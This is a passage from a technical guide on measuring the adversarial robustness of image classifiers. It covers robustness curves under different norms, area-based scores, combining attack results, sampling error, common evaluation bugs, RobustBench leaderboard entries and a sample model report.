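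The stretch differs between classifiers, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross under one norm and not under another. Suppose one classifier uses only the first of two pixels and has radii of 2 and 4 on two images, in any norm. A second classifier weights both pixels equally and has ℓ∞ radii of 1.8 and 2.5 on the same images. The one-pixel classifier is at least as robust at every ℓ∞ budget. In ℓ2, the two-pixel classifier's radii are $\sqrt2$ times larger, at 2.55 and 3.54, so it is more robust than the one-pixel classifier at a budget of 2.2 and less robust at 3.8.

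When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can change even the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points on both sides of a parabola, all at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to 0% at a single budget. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall gradually, because the points' distances in those norms vary with the slope of the nearby boundary.

Risse and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with MMR for ℓ2 and one trained for several norms. The ℓ2 network was more robust at 2/255 in ℓ∞ but less robust at 0.1 in ℓ2.

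### Thirty defences under a query limit

The most thorough comparison of whole curves is *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Luca Scionis, Luca Melis and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences on 1,000 images each, under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

Running every available attack on every image would take too much computation, so they built a smaller set of minimum-distance attacks for each norm. They chose from seven algorithms, with optional random restarts and versions aimed at particular wrong classes. One was a new version of Auto-PGD that searches for the smallest perturbation in a single run by shrinking its budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure.

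Scionis and colleagues measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Their procedure starts with no attacks. At each step it gives more queries to whichever attack most increases optimality per added query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Optimality is the AttackBench measure of how close an attack comes to the best distances known. The researchers chose the attacks using 17 of the defences and checked them on the other 13. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice wasn't specific to the 17.

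To rank defences, they imagine an ideal model that does as well on each image as the best real model does on that image. If $d(x;f)$ is the distance the attacks find for image $x$ on model $f$, the ideal model's distance is

$$d^*(x)=\max_f d(x;f).$$

They call the ideal model's robustness curve the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a real model's curve by the area under the frontier:

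$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\mathrm{RA}_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\mathrm{RA}^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

The upper limit $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. For models A and B, the best distances are 9, 9, 9, 6 and 14 in the order the images are listed, with a mean of 9.4. Model A's index is 5.8/9.4, or 62%, and model B's is 7.6/9.4, or 81%.

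No model's distance on any image can exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$, so the index is the model's mean distance divided by the ideal model's. Because the denominator is the same for every model under a given norm and dataset, ranking models by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance.

### Large changes in ℓ2, small ones in ℓ∞

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten different budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences changed rank by at least five places across these budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences changed rank by at least two places.

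Counting places exaggerates small differences when many models score about the same. At the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 networks had between 62.2% and 66.7% robust accuracy, so a change of less than five points could move one of them six places. But some of the reversals are large. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks ranked 14th at that budget, with 62.2%, but ranks third in ℓ2 by the index. Also at that budget, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained for several norms. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the several-norm network has a slightly higher index, 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

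The choice matters much less in ℓ∞. Ranking the CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy at 8/255 gives almost the same order as ranking them by the index, and no network moves more than two places. Scionis and colleagues report only one ℓ∞ pair whose order reverses beyond the customary budget, and that pair is on ImageNet.

However, their scores imply that the accuracy curves of other ℓ∞ pairs cross at some budget. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest index had 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, behind two others with 67.9% and 67.8%. It can have a larger area than those two only if it is more accurate at other budgets. On ImageNet, the network with the highest accuracy at 4/255 ranks fourth by the index. Most of these reversals are between models with similar scores, so for ℓ∞ the usual budget still separates strong defences from weak ones.

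The choice of norm changes the ranking far more. The table lists five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with each one's index and its rank among all 20.

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
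| ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

The best network under each norm was trained for that norm. The best ℓ∞ network is only 14th in ℓ1, which the full ℓ∞ curve wouldn't show. Training for three norms at once gave a more even result but only 15th place in ℓ∞. On ImageNet the rankings agree much better, and the same three networks are near the top under all four norms. All ten ImageNet defences had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which probably explains some of the agreement.

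### How the new attacks compare with AutoAttack

The 12,000-query attacks were at least as strong as AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 held-out defences in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. That makes the smallest differences, of a few hundredths of a percentage point in ℓ∞, hard to interpret.

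At the customary budgets the comparison needs no such reconstruction:

| Norm | Defences, out of 30, on which the new attacks did at least as well | Average difference on the 13 held-out defences |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 20 | 0.6 points in favour of the new attacks |
| ℓ2 | 29 | 1.5 points in favour of the new attacks |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.2 points in favour of AutoAttack |

The new attacks are only slightly weaker than AutoAttack under ℓ∞, and they also measure robust accuracy at the other budgets. On the held-out defences, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image for a single ℓ∞ budget, depending on how robust the network was. Repeating it at ten budgets would often take far more than 12,000 queries per image. The ℓ2 result is more concerning for existing leaderboards. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy at the customary budget was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the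 new attacks.

The query limits also let a tester reject a weak defence early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, finishing the search can't reverse the order. The several-norm network falls below the leading ℓ∞ network in this way at every ℓ∞ budget. This settles the order only for these attacks, since a better attack might lower the established defence's curve too.

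Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for not showing how close it comes to the worst case. Their own measure only partly solves this, because it compares attacks with the best result from the same seven algorithms. All seven follow gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The researchers accept that they can't fairly test defences that mask gradients. On such a defence, an attack could score 99% for optimality even if the curve was badly wrong.

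### The case against relying on one budget

Liang and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one budget is misleading because the model that leads at that budget may not lead at others. They interpret the familiar trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy the same way, suggesting that an ordinary network may be the most robust at a budget of zero and an adversarially trained one at 8/255. They prefer the robustness radius, which also identifies the images on which a model is weakest.

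The crossings in ℓ1 and ℓ2 support their main point, but their further claim that the radius is more reliable is less convincing. They reason that a fixed-budget problem can have many different solutions, whereas all solutions to the minimum-distance problem share the same radius, but only exact solutions are guaranteed to share it. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, FAB gave a median ℓ1 radius of 10.5 and their own solver gave 7.3, although the two agreed closely in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A tester who draws an ℓ1 curve with one weak minimum-distance attack can therefore get the whole curve wrong.

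### The case for a fixed budget

A curve of accuracy at every budget doesn't show which budgets matter. Testing at a fixed budget checks whether a classifier meets a specific requirement. If people's labels stay the same for perturbations up to 8/255 and an attacker can't go further, the classifier that is more accurate at 8/255 is the better choice, even if its accuracy collapses at 9/255.

Testing at a single budget also lets the tester put all the computation into one search. For the final attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, searching over budgets with six rounds of halving would have raised the maximum from 40,000 gradients per image to 240,000. For a defence that needs a specially designed attack, a reliable result at one budget is more useful than a full curve from a standard attack that doesn't work on it.

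Adversarial training prepares a network for one norm and one budget, so testing at that budget checks what the designers tried to achieve. Results at much larger budgets may mostly reflect differences in what the networks trained on. An ℓ1 budget of 12 permits ℓ2 changes of up to about 3.5, so a network trained at that budget would be trained on some perturbations with ℓ2 norms far above 0.5. That may be why the ℓ1 network rises from 14th place to third in ℓ2. But a real attacker has no reason to stop at the training budget, and testing only there can't detect a network whose robustness ends just beyond it.

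### What an area score leaves out

Replacing the customary budget with an area still requires choosing a range of budgets and how to weight them. The index gives every budget from zero to $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ the same weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is set by the most robust image on the model that handles it best. The range can include budgets large enough that people would label the perturbed images differently.

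The size of the index also depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding one very robust model raises the frontier and lowers the other models' scores. If the attacks stay the same, the order of the existing models doesn't change, because their mean distances don't change. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their set of models so that later scores are comparable.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) warn against relying on average certified robustness in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They studied classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. If a share $p$ of the copies gets that answer and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer provably stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Researchers commonly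 compared training methods by the average of this radius, counting misclassified images as zero.

The radius grows very steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the images, but its average radius is about 1.9σ with the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image. A classifier that is right on 90% of the copies of every image averages only about 1.3σ.

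Sun and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks to exploit this by dropping hard images and concentrating on easy ones. At a noise level of 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.56 with ordinary noise training to 0.76, the highest of the seven methods compared, but accuracy at a radius of zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend choosing a radius of interest, comparing the best models at that radius, and repeating this at several radii.

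The steep formula is specific to noisy voting, so attack-based averages shouldn't favour easy images as strongly. The constant classifier is a problem for both kinds of average, because on ten equally common classes it has 10% robust accuracy at every budget. Over the full ℓ∞ range from 0 to 1, the area under its robust accuracy curve is 0.1, more than three times the mean radius of 0.030 that Liang and colleagues estimated for a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network.

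A better average would cover only the budgets that matter. A tester can choose weights $w(\varepsilon)$ that add up to 1 and compute

$$\int \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,w(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

Putting all the weight on 8/255 gives the usual score, and spreading the weight evenly gives a rescaled area under the curve of accuracy against budget. With even weights from 0 to 8/255, model A scores 65% and model B 80%, so even a tester who rules out larger budgets has to decide whether the smaller ones matter. If the attacker can always use the full 8/255, the smaller budgets don't matter and model A is the better choice. If many attackers can manage only 4/255, model B is probably safer.

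## Counting and reporting the results

Once the attacks have finished, the tester knows which of them made the classifier wrong on each image. An image counts as robust only if every attack failed on it. Here is the count for five images and three attacks:

| Image | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | robust |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | robust |
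| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | not robust |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | not robust |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not robust |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Accuracy is 60% under each attack, and so is the average, but only two of the five images are classified correctly under all three, so robust accuracy is 40%. Image 5 would still count as a failure even if an attack happened to change its prediction to the correct class.

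As with several norms, the separate percentages don't determine the combined score, which here could be anything from 20% to 60%.

Averaging accuracy across attacks can badly overstate robustness when some of the attacks are weak. On JEM-1, a randomised classifier that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack left accuracies of 9.15%, 13.85%, 62.71% and 79.25%. The average is 41%, but accuracy against all four combined was 8.15%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports a similar case, in which the four attacks left a face-recognition network with accuracies of 2.2%, 3.0%, 34.9% and 88.0% separately and 0% together.

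Combining attacks lowers measured accuracy less when the attacks are similar. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a combined score over FGSM, PGD runs of two lengths, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the strongest single attack left 51.07% accuracy and the combination left 49.73%. AutoAttack, a more varied set, left 48.10%, so it found errors that the four fairly similar attacks missed.

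### Denominators and clean accuracy

Robust accuracy is a share of all test images. Attack success rate is usually a share of the images that the classifier got right before the attack. If both use the same images and attacks,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy is another name for ordinary accuracy.

The documentation for *RobustBench* includes a sample run on 50 images, and the classifier gets 46 of them right before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fools it on 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss fools it on 1 of the remaining 27. Robust accuracy is therefore 26/50, or 52%. The attack success rate is 20/46, or 43.5%. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives 56.5%, which overstates robust accuracy because it leaves out the four images the classifier got wrong from the start. The 1 in 27 is also a poor measure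 of the second attack's strength, since AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

Attack success rates can make a poor classifier look good. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the network in 92nd place has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. The network in tenth place has 92.44% and 67.31%, yet the attack success rate is 27% for both networks.

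Clean accuracy matters in its own right because most images a classifier receives may come from ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. Suppose an ordinary network has 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while a robust one has 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images.

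Readers also need the clean accuracy of an ordinary network to see how much accuracy is lost in making a network robust. *VanillaBench* compared RobustBench's networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related design. The robust networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR figures are approximate because many of those designs had no published score for an ordinary network, so *VanillaBench* used the score of a related design instead.

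### Sampling error

A different set of test images would have given a different score. If the images are a random sample of $N$ from a much larger population and the measured share is $p$, a 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±14 percentage points for 50 images, ±3.1 for 1,000, ±1.4 for 5,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. The network in the sample run above scored 52% on its 50 images, but 59.53% on the full test set. The run used only two attacks, and using fewer attacks can't lower the score, so the difference comes almost entirely from the choice of images.

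This interval doesn't include the error from using a weak attack, and testing more images doesn't reduce that error. A measured accuracy of 50% ± 1 can still fall to 10% under a better attack.

Random choices inside the attack usually affect the result much less than the sampling of test images does. Over five runs on JEM-1, AutoAttack's combined score had a standard deviation of 0.05 points, while the sampling interval for a score of 8.15% on 10,000 images is about ±0.5 points.

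When models are tested on the same images, they share much of the sampling error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out the FAB attack. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, for the baseline models as well as its own. Comparisons within the paper are still fair, but comparing its new model with a leaderboard figure would favor that model by about half a point.

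### Comparing two models image by image

Suppose model A keeps 520 of 1,000 images and model B keeps 500. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the uncertainty in the difference would be ±4.4 points, and a lead of 2 points would mean very little. On the same images, most of that uncertainty cancels out. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only A is robust and $c$ the number on which only B is. For small differences, the lead and its interval are approximately

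$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{N}.$$

| Only A robust | Only B robust | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 2.0 ± 1.4 points |
| 160 | 140 | 2.0 ± 3.4 points |

The accuracies are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that A is better. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the tester publishes the result for each image.

Even a clear lead shows only that one trained network beats another on these attacks. To compare training methods, the tester has to train several networks with each method. Pan reports an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack over four CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a lead of 0.46 points over the strongest published fast method. A comparison of one run each could have missed a lead that small. The tester also has to report failed runs. Without Pan's safeguard, the same training setup collapsed about half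 the time, and readers could not see this from an average over the successful runs.

### Errors that change the problem

Some mistakes leave the attack running normally on a slightly different problem. The units of the budget are a common source:

| What the tester sets | Largest change to a pixel value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 0.031 | 7.9 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 |
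| 8/255 after normalisation | about 2 |

Normalisation means subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Many networks take normalised input. If the attack adds 8/255 to the normalised values, it changes the actual pixels by only about a quarter of that, and the score is far too high. If it also clips the normalised values to between 0 and 1, it turns every darker-than-average pixel into an average one, which can exceed the budget many times over and make the score too low. Making normalisation the first layer of the model prevents both errors, because the attack then works on ordinary pixel values. Converting the altered images back to pixels and measuring the largest change, which should be very close to 8/255, shows whether the attack was applied correctly.

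Rounding 8/255 down to 0.031 could raise a network's score enough to change its rank. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the small CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section lost four to six points of accuracy per 1/255. At that rate, using 0.031 adds about half a point to the score, and using 0.03 adds one and a half to two points. RobustBench marks seven CIFAR-10 entries as using 0.031. Four of them are among the seven networks in places 63 to 69, whose scores span only 0.73 points, so half a point could reorder most of that group.

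A bug can also let the attack go outside the allowed set, which makes the score too low. This happened in the first re-evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere". When AutoAttack finishes, it prints the largest perturbation, the highest and lowest pixel values and the number of invalid values. In the sample run, the largest perturbation was 0.03137, pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and there were no invalid values, all as they should be. A separate program should repeat the measurement on the saved images, as in the corrected re-evaluation.

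Saving the images can undo the attack. Attacks usually produce values between the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so a pixel at 107.6 is saved as 108, or as 107 in programs that drop the fraction. An image that had only just crossed the decision boundary may then cross back, which raises the measured accuracy when the tester reloads the files. Storing the values as 32-bit floating-point numbers avoids this. If a real attacker would have to submit 8-bit files, the tester should instead count the results for the reloaded images and check their distances again. A budget of 0.031, for example, allows a change of 7.9 levels but not the 8 levels it rounds to.

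Resizing images can also change the test without anyone noticing. RobustBench used to enlarge and crop the images in its ImageNet test of fog, blur and similar distortions, although they were already the right size. When it removed that step in May 2022, the top two models switched places in the ranking.

A network left in training mode may switch off random units or normalise each image using the other images in its batch, which can raise or lower the score. Clean accuracy often differs from the published figure, and the network may give different logits for the same image when the tester runs it twice or puts the image in a different batch. The tester can check for both problems by reloading the model in evaluation mode and running the saved images through it in a new order.

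Choosing the checkpoint (the saved version of the network) by its score on the test images inflates the reported accuracy. This is hard to detect because every number in the final test can be correct. If 20 checkpoints differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will on average score about 0.6 points above the typical one. Only a test on new images would reveal the excess. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. An earlier group had set aside 1,024 training images and picked the checkpoint that did best on them under a 40-step PGD attack. Wu and colleagues used the last checkpoint. Choosing the strongest attack on the test images is legitimate, however, because every adversarial example it finds is a real error.

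### RobustBench

RobustBench runs the same test on other people's models. It reports clean and robust accuracy and lists each model's design and any extra training data. *RobustBench* sets three conditions for the models it admits:

- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero.
- The model gives the same output every time for the same image.
- Classifying an image doesn't involve running an optimisation.

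The organisers exclude defences that break these rules because such defences usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and because no standard attack works reliably on them. The rules may exclude a good defence, but the organisers accept this to keep the scores reliable. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model. RobustBench may temporarily list a model that doesn't meet these two requirements, but marks the result as unverified.

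The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and invite others to try stronger attacks. The leaderboard shows each network's AutoAttack score and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest score that any valid attack has produced. It ranks networks by best known accuracy, and readers should use that figure. *VanillaBench* used the AutoAttack score and so named the wrong CIFAR-10 network as the most robust.

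AutoAttack gives a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. The organisers added this warning because of the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack lowered the score by more than ten points and extra restarts then more than halved it.

The warning can't detect a defence that hinders both kinds of attack. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The table compares three networks with and without it, using the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

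| Network | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add between one and about two points. Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for MeanSparse in the backward pass gives lower scores, which put all three networks slightly below their scores without MeanSparse. None of the three entries has a reliability warning. An AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence for a new component than for plain adversarial training, even when the model meets all the rules.

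### Current top results

These were the leading ℓ∞ entries for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 and for ImageNet in February 2026. Swin-L is a large vision transformer, and MIMIR trains the network by having it fill in hidden parts of images.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
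| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | The second Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

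Two papers report higher scores than any on the RobustBench leaderboard, but RobustBench hasn't listed or independently checked either result. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a vision transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy. They describe this as 3.9 points above the previous record, but it is 1.3 points above the current top entry. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. That is 11 points above the top listed model, far more than sampling error could explain.

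*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a still higher CIFAR-10 score, 76.63%, for a randomised defence. The score comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. This kind of model is not eligible for RobustBench, and its score is not directly comparable with those of the leaders there. AutoAttack badly overstated the robustness of another randomised defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", so the new defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it before anyone treats the figure as a record.

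Small gaps on the leaderboard often don't show which model is more robust. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, and *EasyRobust* (2025) ranks models on the same images. The top two networks are 0.12 points apart, or six images. If they disagreed on just 100 of the 5,000, the uncertainty in the difference would be ±0.4 points.

A gap between two models' scores can also reflect how hard people have tried to break each one. The first two CIFAR-10 networks are 61 images apart, but only the second has had an attack designed for it, so some of the gap may come from the stronger test. Their order is still the best estimate available, since nobody has published a lower score for the first.

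Larger gaps may be real without showing that one training method is better. Two entries from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* use the same method but score 70.69% and 67.31%. The first has a bigger network and used 50 million synthetic training images, while the second used 20 million. Many entries are also related to one another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) excluded seven of the top 24 ImageNet models to get a set independent of two leading networks. The seven included those two networks and three models built directly on one or the other.

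### A model report

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to describe every attack and its settings, and prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. When a later attack has lowered a rival defence's score, the comparison should use the lower figure. They also ask for the code, the exact model tested and a one-line command that classifies an image with the full defence. These save later testers from having to rebuild the defence, which took five times as long as attacking it when some of the same researchers re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences.

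The values below are invented, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with no other defence.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | WideResNet-28-10, evaluation mode, normalisation inside the model. Checkpoint chosen on 1,024 held-out training images |
| Attacker's access and goal | Weights, code and preprocessing all known; any wrong class counts |
| Distance and budget | ℓ∞, exactly 8/255, on pixels from 0 to 1 |
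| Reason for the budget | Comparison with published scores. Outside labellers gave a new label to 2 of 100 altered images and 1 of 100 originals |
| Test images | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Clean accuracy | 9,120 right (91.20%); ordinary network of the same design, 96.0% |
| Standard attacks | AutoAttack, standard version, default settings |
| Additional attack | Auto-PGD, margin loss, 500 steps, 5 random starts |
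| Images still right after each attack | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy 6,214; targeted DLR 5,903; FAB 5,903; Square 5,902; additional attack 5,896 |
| Robust accuracy | 5,896 of 10,000: 58.96%, sampling interval ±0.96 points |
| Attack success rate | 3,224 of the 9,120 images first classified correctly: 35.4% |
| Search checks, on 1,000 images | Accuracy fell at each larger budget and reached 0%. One-step attack weaker than PGD. Doubling the additional attack to 1,000 steps found no new errors. Random noise found none that the gradient attacks had missed |
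| Image checks, by a separate program | Largest change 0.031373; pixels from 0 to 1; no invalid values. After saving as 8-bit PNG files, 5,921 images still right |
| Comparison with the baseline, same images and attacks | Baseline 58.11%. Only the new model robust on 312 images, only the baseline on 227: lead of 0.85 ± 0.46 points |
| Repeated training | Three runs: 58.96%, 58.71% and 59.05%. None failed. The first is the model reported here |
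| Released | Code with a one-line command, package versions, weights, altered images as 32-bit values, and the result of every attack on every image |
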